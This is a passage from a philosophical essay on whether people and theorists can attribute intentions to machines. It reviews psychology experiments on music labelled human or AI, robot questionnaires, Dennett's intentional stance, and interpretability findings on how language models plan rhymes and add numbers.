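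Wiese and colleagues conclude that people engage socially with whatever they believe can think. But being told that a human controls a robot's eyes is a reason to believe that the human is using the robot to direct your gaze, not that the robot thinks, just as a two-way radio can pass on someone else's intelligent answers. Participants could have responded to the operator's intentions without attributing any to the robot. The experiment didn't test the more interesting belief here, that the robot's own program had a reason for choosing where to look.

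### Music with a human or an AI label

Steinbeis and Koelsch (2009), in *Understanding the intentions behind man-made products elicits neural activity*, scanned people who believed they were listening to music either written by a composer or generated by a computer. According to the review *Toward a Neural Chronometry for the Aesthetic Experience of Music*, the music was the same in both conditions. When listeners believed a composer had written the music, they showed more activity in a network of brain areas that people typically use to think about other minds. Activity in one of these areas, the anterior medial frontal cortex, was highest in listeners who later reported hearing intentions expressed in the composed pieces.

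Steinbeis and Koelsch interpret this as an automatic response to anything that might be the work of a mind. But they told listeners where the music came from, so their results are better evidence that the response depends on belief than that it is automatic. Someone told that a person wrote a piece may deliberately think about what the composer was trying to say.

Wu and Holmes (2026), in *Is there a "mind" behind the music?*, studied whether people imagine stories as they listen to music. In their first study, 99 American adults heard six one-minute instrumental pieces, all composed by humans, and guessed whether a human or a computer had composed each one. Wu and Holmes combined each guess with the listener's confidence in it, on a scale from −100 (certain it was a computer) to 100 (certain it was a human). The average score was 5. Three quarters of the listeners imagined stories for some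 pieces but not others, and their average score was 25 for the pieces with stories and −17 for the rest.

This doesn't show that believing a human composed the music makes people imagine stories. A listener who has imagined a vivid chase may infer that a human wrote the music, or something in the sound may have suggested both the story and a human composer. The second study therefore controlled what listeners were told about the composer. Three hundred people heard four human compositions and four pieces that software had generated using those compositions as models. While each piece played, the screen displayed either "Composer: Human" or "Composer: AI", and the label was wrong half the time.

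Listeners imagined stories for 57% of the pieces labelled as human-composed and 50% of those labelled as AI-composed. They also found the stories slightly less engaging under the AI label and gave lower ratings when asked whether the music was trying to express something. Whether a human or an AI had actually composed the piece made no detectable difference to the stories.

People can imagine a story without attributing an intention, as when they see one in a cloud. But the ratings of expression suggest that the two are connected, because in the first study those ratings accounted for the relationship between listeners' guesses and their stories. Wu and Holmes call this analysis exploratory. They had also run two smaller experiments with longer descriptions of how an AI system had made the music. The results were in the same direction but mostly not statistically significant.

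Each listener in the labelling study saw both labels and could easily have guessed the study's purpose. *Moral echoes* (Fleckenstein, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues, 2026) reduced this risk by telling 400 participants that the study was about memory, and by telling each person only about human musicians or only about AI models. Everyone listened to three songs with Norwegian lyrics after reading that the creator of each had done something good, bad or neutral. They then rated their emotions and how beautiful and creative they found each song.

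Fleckenstein and colleagues expected higher ratings for songs by humans but found no difference. Their planned sample gave them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations, so they could easily have missed a smaller effect. In Wu and Holmes's study, for example, the labels changed ratings of how engaging the stories were by 0.19 points on a six-point scale, or about 0.17 standard deviations. The song ratings also concerned how listeners felt about the songs, and someone can be moved by a song without thinking its creator meant anything by it.

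Bad behaviour by the supposed creator lowered every kind of rating, and Fleckenstein and colleagues found that the effect did not differ significantly between human and AI creators. This isn't good evidence that listeners treated the AI model as an agent. They may have blamed it for what it had done, or reading about something unpleasant may simply have put them in a worse mood for the next song.

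Listeners' views about creativity may help explain why the results of such studies vary. The review *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* describes two experiments, with 50 and 372 people, that attributed the same music to either AI or a human. People who believed AI had made it appreciated it less and found it less intense, and the effect was stronger in those who thought only humans could be creative.

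Without a label, people may have little idea who made a piece of music. Chang and Jing (2026), in *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, asked 71 people with musical training to judge whether melodies came from a human, an AI system or a collaboration between them. Their answers were only very weakly related to who or what had made the melodies. So in these studies the label gave listeners information they could hardly have got from the notes.

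### When a rolling ball explains the tune

People learn very little from a label such as "AI" about how the music was made. In *Entropy, order and agency*, Schachner and Kim (2018) gave people a mechanism they could understand completely. Sixty adults saw an animated staircase that worked like a xylophone, with a different note on each step. They learned that either a ball or a cartoon character called Fred would come out of a pipe at the top. A curtain then hid the staircase, five notes played, and the adults judged whether the ball or Fred had caused them.

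On one staircase the notes went down in order, so a rolling ball would play a descending scale. On the other they were out of order, so a ball would play a jumble. Participants answered on a scale from −2, for definitely the ball, to 2, for definitely Fred. The averages were as follows:

| Notes that people heard | Staircase with notes in order | Staircase with notes out of order |
|---|---:|---:|
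| Descending scale | −0.72 | 1.07 |
| Scrambled notes | 1.20 | −0.43 |
| Ascending scale | 0.82 | 0.87 |

(The paper prints the scrambled notes in the order that something climbing the second staircase would play, which looks like a slip, since Schachner and Kim say that a ball rolling down would produce them.)

The same descending scale made people suspect Fred on one staircase and the ball on the other. If people simply associated orderly sounds with agents, the scale should have suggested Fred both times. The first staircase provides another test, because a ball rolling down it could produce neither the ascending scale nor the scrambled notes. A separate group of 40 people judged the ascending scale more orderly than the scrambled notes, but participants were no more confident that Fred was there when they heard it.

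This is the reasoning a listener should use when she opens the musical robot and finds a random generator. It also resembles how Bennett expected people to react to his fly-catching animal. But Schachner and Kim excluded 24 people who failed a memory check on how the staircase worked. They also offered only two possible causes, whereas someone who hears music through a wall can think of many.

A more important limit on what the result implies about minds is that a mechanism inside an agent need not be a rival explanation to the agent. The ball and Fred are rivals because only one of them came out of the pipe. But if Fred played the scale, a biologist could describe how his nerves and muscles moved his feet, and that would be no reason to think Fred wasn't there. Finding a mechanism inside a machine is a reason to withdraw an attribution only if what the mechanism does is incompatible with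 that attribution. For example, the operation of a random generator is incompatible with the claim that the machine chose a tune.

### Questionnaires about robots

Researchers also ask people directly how they understand robots. The most developed questionnaire, according to Datteri, is the InStance test, which Marchesi and colleagues published in 2019. It contains 34 scenarios with the humanoid robot iCub, each shown in three photographs. Participants move a slider between a description that uses mental terms and one that is meant to avoid them, and the researchers convert the answers into a score from 0 to 100.

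In one scenario, iCub is playing cards with a man. When he looks away, it leans towards his cards and then returns to its original position. The participant can say that iCub was trying to cheat or that it lost its balance for a moment. In another, a girl points at a ball and iCub hands it to her. The participant can say that iCub understood that she wanted the ball or that it tracked the movement of her hand.

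Someone who moves the slider towards "trying to cheat" may not believe that iCub has any desires. She may just find this the most convenient description, or think it is what the experimenter wants to hear. Other researchers have distinguished attributing mental states to robots from believing that robots have them, but the questionnaire doesn't measure this difference. Some of the supposedly non-mental answers also involve mental states. Datteri points out that a robot that tracks a hand may need an internal representation of where the hand is.

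Datteri's main criticism is that the test measures whether people attribute mental states to the robot but not whether they expect it to act rationally on them, which is the other half of the intentional stance. People can't predict behavior from beliefs and desires alone. A pedestrian may think that a driverless car wants to avoid hurting her, but before she steps into the road, she also has to decide whether it will act sensibly on that desire.

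Datteri's example is a robotic vacuum cleaner with a low battery. Two people agree that it wants to recharge and believes its docking station is in the kitchen. One assumes it will do whatever is most rational, while the other assumes it follows a fixed rule and turns towards whichever room it believes the docking station is in. Both expect it to turn towards the kitchen. But if a chair blocks the direct route and it could go round through the hall, the first will expect it to do so and the second may expect it to push against the chair. Only the first has taken Dennett's stance, yet both could give the same answers to a questionnaire about what the machine wants and believes.

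Datteri is right that the total score can't show whether a person expects the robot to act rationally, because only some of Marchesi and colleagues' scenarios involve rationality. Someone who says that iCub was trying to cheat presumably sees leaning towards the cards as a sensible way to find out what they are. Other descriptions, such as "iCub likes round objects", don't connect a mental state to any particular action.

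Asking people what a robot will do next would be a better test. Datteri suggests adapting a 1995 experiment by Gergely and colleagues on 12-month-old infants. One group repeatedly watched a ball curve around an obstacle to reach its destination. A second group saw the ball take the same path with the obstacle behind it, so the curve was a pointless detour. The experimenters then removed the obstacle. Infants in the first group were more surprised when the ball took the familiar curved path than when it went straight, although they had never seen it go straight.

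Datteri thinks this experiment tested whether the infants attributed both mental states and rationality to the ball. But he argues that an observer can treat a system as rational by assuming only that it has a goal and pursues it efficiently, without attributing any mental states to it. The infants might have done the same. To show that they attributed a belief, an experimenter would have to create a case in which the ball had missed some information, such as the removal of the obstacle, and test whether the infants still expected it to take the detour.

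Datteri notes the same gap in the gaze experiments, where the researchers changed how likely people were to take the intentional stance but didn't check whether they had taken it. This may not matter if the aim is only to explain a fast shift of attention, but it matters much more if the results are supposed to show how people predict what a robot will do.

### Musicians who call a machine "he"

Linson built a machine that improvises with human players. In *The expressive stance*, he reports that some of the musicians in his studies called it "he" or "she" even though they knew it was a machine. He compares them with loggers in the Maine woods who, according to Dennett, always called a tree "he" and would say that a young spruce wanted to spread its limbs.

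So knowing that something is a machine doesn't stop people from talking about it as if it were a person. This is compatible with the musical staircase result. People who knew how the ball rolled could work out exactly which notes it would play, so they didn't need to think about what it wanted. A musician who knows only that her partner is a machine still has to anticipate what it will play next, and treating it as another player may be the easiest way to do that.

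But a pronoun is weak evidence of what the musicians believed. Sailors call ships "she" without thinking that ships have plans. Better evidence would be that the musicians expected the machine to respond to a musical idea, or felt ignored when it didn't. Even then, they might have been taking the stance only during the performance.

### Can people's reactions settle who is right?

The experiments show which facts people treat as relevant when they attribute intentions, but a predictable and widely shared reaction can still be wrong. Even if every listener in the world thought that composers mean something by their music and computers don't, they could all be mistaken, just as people were when they classed whales as fish. In some of these studies, participants' reactions were certainly mistaken, because the experimenters had misled them about the source.

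Because "intention" is an everyday word, the way people use it bears on what it means. If a philosopher's account of intention implied that hardly anyone had ever used the word correctly, that would be a good reason to doubt the account. But people can use a word competently without knowing what makes it apply, and pressing a key 10 milliseconds sooner isn't a considered judgement about a word.

The labels also don't distinguish between internal design and design history. A listener who is told that a human wrote a piece learns that the composer has a human brain and grew up among other people. Either fact may lead her to rate the music as more expressive. She may also treat the label only as evidence that the composer was trying to say something.

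A better experiment would describe two machines with identical mechanisms and surroundings, one built by engineers and the other formed by accident. If participants understood that the mechanisms were identical but attributed intentions only to the first machine, they would be treating design history as part of what it is to have intentions. Millikan might welcome that result, but a follower of Dennett could still say that the participants were mistaken.

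## Language models, their training and their internal design

The people who build a large language model start out knowing little more about how it works than a listener who knows only that it is called an "AI". In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains that its engineers don't program Claude directly and don't understand how it does most of what it does. But they can record how they trained it and can read or change any number inside it while it runs, which makes its design history and internal design unusually easy to study.

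A language model contains many adjustable numbers called parameters. During pre-training, it receives stretches of text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the word that actually came next more probable. Developers usually follow this with post-training, in which the model learns from examples of well-followed instructions and from pairs of answers that human judges have compared. People choose the text, the examples and the standards for judging, but not the steps by which the model gets from a question to an answer.

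Block could say that a programmer had already thought of every reply his machine gave. Nobody typed in a language model's replies, but the model may have memorised some of them from its training text and worked out others. Researchers have to examine the model's internal mechanism to tell which replies were memorised and which were worked out.

### Memorising sums and working them out

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a transformer, the type of network used in language models, that was small enough to understand almost completely. They trained it to add numbers as if on a clock face with 113 hours, where 55 + 71 gives 126 − 113 = 13. The network trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, or about 3,800.

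It soon got the training sums right but did badly on the others, because it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, it suddenly began to get nearly all the others right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking". Nanda and colleagues worked out the method the network had learned:

1. It turns the two numbers, *a* and *b*, into angles *wa* and *wb*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number.
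2. It combines them to get the sine and cosine of *w*(*a* + *b*). A full turn brings an angle back to where it started, as clock addition requires.
3. For each possible answer *c*, it calculates cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is correct.
4. It does this for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds the results and chooses the answer with the highest total.

A single value of *k* would not separate the answers clearly. With *k* = 14 alone, an answer that was 8 too high would score 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. If all five values counted equally, that wrong answer would score about 1.4, against 5 for the correct one.

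To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the calculation. The network performed much worse when they removed any one of the five values, but slightly better when they removed everything except those five.

The memorising network and the finished one give the same answers to the training sums but different answers to most others, so they aren't behaviourally equivalent. A judge could tell them apart by asking about sums outside the training set, as Levesque's judge does with lists of numbers. But the mechanism began to change long before such a test would have detected it. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, performance hardly changed on either set of sums. Yet as training went on, removing the five values did more and more damage to the answers on the training sums, because the network was gradually switching from memorising those answers to calculating them.

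In Levesque's terms, the network first memorised part of Book A and then learned something like Book B. A programmer could also write out all 12,769 answers in a table. We would then have two real systems that give the same answer to every sum, although only the network calculates it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the network's change as a move from rote memorisation to principled understanding. The network did learn a principle, but "understanding" seems too strong a word for a network that can do nothing with a sum except give the answer, and nothing about it suggests an intention.

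Training on one task can also produce more than one general method. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes earlier work in which transformers learned clock addition by either of two methods, nicknamed "Clock" and "Pizza". Block would presumably treat these networks like his Martians, and would not rank either method below the other just because it is unfamiliar.

A network's training is evidence about which mechanism it has. Nanda and colleagues' networks didn't grok without weight decay or a similar restraint. Weight decay keeps the parameters small during training, which favours the general method because it needs smaller parameters than memorising does. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the insides of AI models, this explanation correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the general method goes back to memorising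 when trained on too few examples. But inspecting the finished network gives better evidence than its training record does.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

Commercial language models are far too large for anyone to fully work out their internal design. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million "features", each of which becomes active in particular circumstances. Many correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or the word "rabbit". The researchers traced how the features affected one another, then tested their conclusions by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

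In one experiment, researchers gave a language model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked it to complete a rhyming couplet. It continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that it did not leave the choice of rhyme until the end of the line, even though it produces one word at a time.

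These features also affected the words in between. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line that led up to "habit" instead. When they took a feature for "green" from another poem and activated it at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "green". The same change had no effect at other points. In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting features for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

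Block's machine would respond differently to this kind of change. If someone replaced the last word of the couplet on its tape with "green", it would type "His hunger was like a starving green", because nothing in the machine fits the earlier words to the last one. Claude 3.5 Haiku did fit the earlier words to the new ending. After a line about the moon's gentle light, for example, it wrote about a meadow's "verdant green". It had a state that represented a word it had not yet written, and that state affected the words leading up to it.

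That is a good deal of what people mean by planning, but the model was less flexible than a competent poet. When researchers suppressed "rabbit", it found another rhyme. When they inserted "green", it wrote towards "green" even though that doesn't rhyme with "light". A competent poet would probably notice the problem and look for another word. The experiment also concerned a single line, and the user had supplied the goal of rhyming. We can reasonably say that the model planned to end the line with "rabbit", but this is no evidence that it has lasting projects of its own.

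Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successes. Even in those cases, they explained only a small part of what the model was doing. They showed that the model sometimes plans its rhymes, but not how often language models plan in general.

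An agent also needs something like preferences. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes a search for these in Google's Gemma-3-27b. The researchers trained simple detectors called probes to predict from the model's internal activity which tasks it would choose. The probes still worked when new instructions changed the model's preferences. Changing the activity that the probes had identified had only a weak effect on the model's choices. This is much less convincing than the rhyme experiment, because a state can predict a choice well without doing much to cause it.

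### A small table inside a calculation

Lindsey and colleagues also found a look-up table inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, though it is much smaller than Block's. To add 36 and 59, the model uses two paths at once. One estimates that the total is near 92. The other uses a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9, and determines that the answer ends in 5. The model combines these results to get 95.

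The same feature was also active where nobody had asked for a sum, such as in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 1959 to the journal's volume number gives the year of publication, in this case 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. A system that stores the answer to 6 + 9 and can use it in a bibliography is very different from one that stores whole conversations. As with Levesque's Book B, stored answers of this kind are no reason to deny that the model calculates.

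When asked how it had got 95, the model described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. Lindsey and colleagues found no sign that it had done this, so in this case its internal mechanism was better evidence of how it added than its own explanation. They point out that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums by a separate process. A model's account of its own intentions could be wrong for the same reason.

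Other experiments found intermediate steps that a pure look-up table would lack. The model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas by activating features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers substituted features for California, it answered "Sacramento". The model also used a more direct association between Dallas and Austin, so it relied only partly on working out the state first.

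Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The model used many of the same features each time. When they replaced its features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, it gave a suitable synonym in each language. A table that matched strings of characters would need a separate change for every language.

Shieber's argument about storage had already ruled out a complete table of conversations, but it left open many other mechanisms, including large collections of memorised phrases and tricks. These experiments show that at least some of the model's replies depend on states that stand for things and that the model can combine in new ways.

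### Training as a source of function

These findings concern how a model works now. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that its history matters too. They ask whether the internal states of a model trained only on text can be about anything except text. The published version (2026) uses two conditions from teleosemantics. To be about something in the world, a state must carry information about it, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

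A model can meet the information condition indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard or read about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière think human writing connects a language model to uranium in much the same way.

Their main argument that a model can also meet the selection condition is based on post-training. Suppose human judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more accurate one. Training then strengthens the internal states that help the model answer accurately, because those states carry information about the world. On this view, the states acquire the function of carrying that information, as a frog's visual state acquired the function of indicating insects. A model that gives a false answer may then be misrepresenting the world, rather than merely producing an unusual string of words.

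Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pre-training alone can sometimes be enough. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a small network that other researchers trained on records of Othello games to predict legal moves. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, but it developed internal states that recorded which squares each player held. When researchers changed one of these states from "yours" to "mine", the network predicted moves that fitted the altered board. Tracking the board helped the network predict the next move, so training could have selected these states for tracking the board. Ordinary text has fewer strict rules than Othello, so the argument is weaker for a general language model.

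*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* challenges the argument from post-training, concluding that fine-tuning directs a model's representations towards what people believe, as expressed in their texts and annotations, rather than towards the world itself. Suppose most judges of a model's answers think that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. They will reward the model for saying so, and training will strengthen whatever state predicts their opinion. If the judges are usually right, the model will score well whether its state tracks the facts or their beliefs. This resembles the dispute over whether the frog's state is about food or about small dark moving things.

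The objection is weaker when success doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to newer models that control robots and learn from images, bodily states and actions. Some of these models' internal states persist because they help the robot choose actions that work. If a robot is learning to pick up cups, dropping one counts as a failure whatever anyone believes.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) accepts that a model's states can have functions but derives them from how people design, deploy and use the model. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, that is one of its functions even if it was trained only to predict text. A part of the chatbot gets its function from what it contributes, even if nobody knows about the part. Similarly, the Romans didn't know that tiny mineral plates made their concrete last in seawater,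 but the plates still served the purpose the Romans used the concrete for.

This account suits engineers, who usually want to know why a model fails at its present job. It also resembles Dennett's treatment of the vending machine in Panama, whose states changed meaning when its owners used it differently. But it makes the content of a model's states depend partly on other people's intentions, so it can't show by itself that the model has any intentions of its own.

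The two accounts disagree about a case that Coelho Mollo and Millière call "Swamp LLM". Developers normally start training from random parameters. Suppose the random parameters of an untrained model happen to be exactly those of a trained one. The two models would give the same answers by the same steps. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the lucky model's states would be about nothing, though even a little further training would begin to change that. If deployment is what matters, a company could give those states content simply by using the lucky model as a chatbot. (An ordinary copy of a trained model is not a Swamp LLM, because its parameters are what they are because of the training.)

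If we ask the lucky model for the couplet about the carrot, it will activate the same features at the line break and write the same line. If we suppress "rabbit", it will write a line that ends in "habit" instead. The model's history may affect whether its word "rabbit" refers to rabbits. But the state at the line break leads the model to produce that word through whatever wording the sentence allows, and this seems enough to say which word it is aiming for. So the lucky model could have the simple kind of plan that Lindsey and colleagues found, even if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right about reference.

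Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that meaningful internal states are enough for a mind, or even for understanding language. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* takes the opposite side on what models write, arguing that it has no meaning. The same words can express different things on different occasions, so the paper argues that only a speaker's intentions can settle what they mean, and that language models lack the attitudes this requires. For example, "bank" can mean a riverside or a business. But if researchers found that internal features representing rivers caused a model to write "bank" and then guided the rest of the sentence, those features could help settle the word's meaning, as a speaker's intention would. The argument therefore can't simply assume that models lack such states.

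### Training as a reason for doubt

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober draw a more sceptical lesson from how people make these systems in their mimicry argument, which concerns consciousness. When a person says her knee hurts, we normally take this as a sign of pain. But if designers build a machine to reproduce the outward signs of human consciousness, we have another explanation for those signs, so they are poor evidence that the machine is conscious, although it may be.

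Jonathan Birch describes a similar difficulty, which he calls the "gaming problem", for tests of sentience, the capacity to have feelings such as pain and pleasure. A model trained on an enormous amount of human writing can reproduce whatever people treat as evidence of feelings, whether or not it has any. An octopus that tends a wound didn't learn to do so from human writing, so its behaviour is better evidence. Birch therefore recommends looking for signs of sentience in how a model processes information rather than in what it writes.

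The same point applies to a parrot that has lived in a hospital. If it says "my knee hurts", the obvious explanation is that patients used to say so, and nobody would examine its knee. The parrot may still be in pain, but we need other evidence to find out.

*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) objects that we also judge other people by their behaviour. It argues that if a machine behaved exactly like a person in every interaction, we could treat the two differently only because of something outside the interaction, which it regards as a metaphysical commitment. But a system's training is outside the interaction and is an ordinary fact that anyone can investigate. Discovering how Jones played chess against two grandmasters required no metaphysics, but it was a good reason to stop treating the games as a sign of talent.

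The doubt applies most clearly to what models write about their own intentions. If a model writes "I intend to finish this by Friday", it may do so because people often write such sentences. One model's false account of how it added 36 and 59 shows that what a model writes about itself can be wrong.

Imitation is a weaker reason to doubt a system's intentions when we infer them from what the system can do. A machine could reproduce every outward sign of pain without feeling any, but it can't reliably imitate a good chess player in new positions without finding good moves. It may find them by a method that people don't use, or look them up in an endgame table, so success doesn't prove that it plans. Learning by imitation doesn't rule out planning, though. The couplet about the carrot imitates human verse, and the model produced it by choosing a rhyme in advance. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*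 (2024) allows for something similar on a larger scale, since researchers might find that the mechanisms behind an AI agent's mimicry are functionally equivalent to those behind human behaviour.

The same training can therefore support one attribution while weakening the evidence for another. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, learning from human writing helps make a model's word "knee" refer to knees. The same learning also makes "my knee hurts" poor evidence that the model is in pain, if Schwitzgebel, Pober and Birch are right. Both claims can be true because Coelho Mollo and Millière treat training as part of what gives a state its content, whereas the sceptics treat it as evidence about consciousness or feelings.

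### The training process as designer

Under Dennett's approach, the best way to describe a model is the one that best predicts its behavior, so most of these questions can be set aside. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, an essay posted in May 2024, argues that the intentional stance predicts best. Users can't predict much by thinking about graphics chips, and the developers never wrote down the steps the model follows. But anyone who asks a model a question and expects an informed answer is already treating it as something that knows things and wants to help. Researchers also commonly describe models in terms of reasoning, knowledge and goals. The essay attributes "beliefs" to a model based on its training text, and a "goal" based on the task it has received.

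A reader of the essay objected that the intentional stance fails where language models have what Dennett and Davidson would call "shocking gaps" in understanding, such as when they confidently make things up. This objection depends on how often the stance fails, so it weakens as models improve. Another reader pointed out that we can say a thermostat "wants" to keep a room warm without expecting it to plan far ahead. Similarly, people who say that a model wants something may have to learn from experience which of their usual expectations about wanting apply to it.

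The essay compares the intentional stance with a design stance on which human programmers are the designers. But someone could instead treat the training process as the designer, much as biologists treat natural selection. Nobody wrote out the steps by which an image classifier recognises a cat, yet we can predict what it will do by assuming that training designed it to sort pictures, without attributing beliefs about cats to it. In the same way, we can predict what a language model will do by considering what its training rewarded.

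The two approaches sometimes lead to different predictions. Someone who takes the intentional stance toward Claude 3.5 Haiku might expect an honest and knowledgeable assistant to describe how it really added 36 and 59, or to admit that it doesn't know. Someone who considers its training would expect the explanation that people usually write, which is the one it gave. Once we know about this mistake, we can attribute to the model a false belief about its own arithmetic, but its training gives us a reason to predict such a mistake in advance.

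We still need the intentional stance when we think about a model's training. Suppose a user asks a model to continue a letter by a man who thinks the Earth is flat. Its training makes it likely to write what such a man would write, and to predict that, we have to consider what he believes and wants. We would be attributing those beliefs to the man, not to the model. If the user then asks for directions from London to Sydney, a model trained to be a helpful assistant will probably give a route that makes sense on a round Earth. An observer who had seen only the letter could easily have attributed the wrong beliefs to the model. Knowing about its training or asking it a few more questions would have helped her avoid the mistake.
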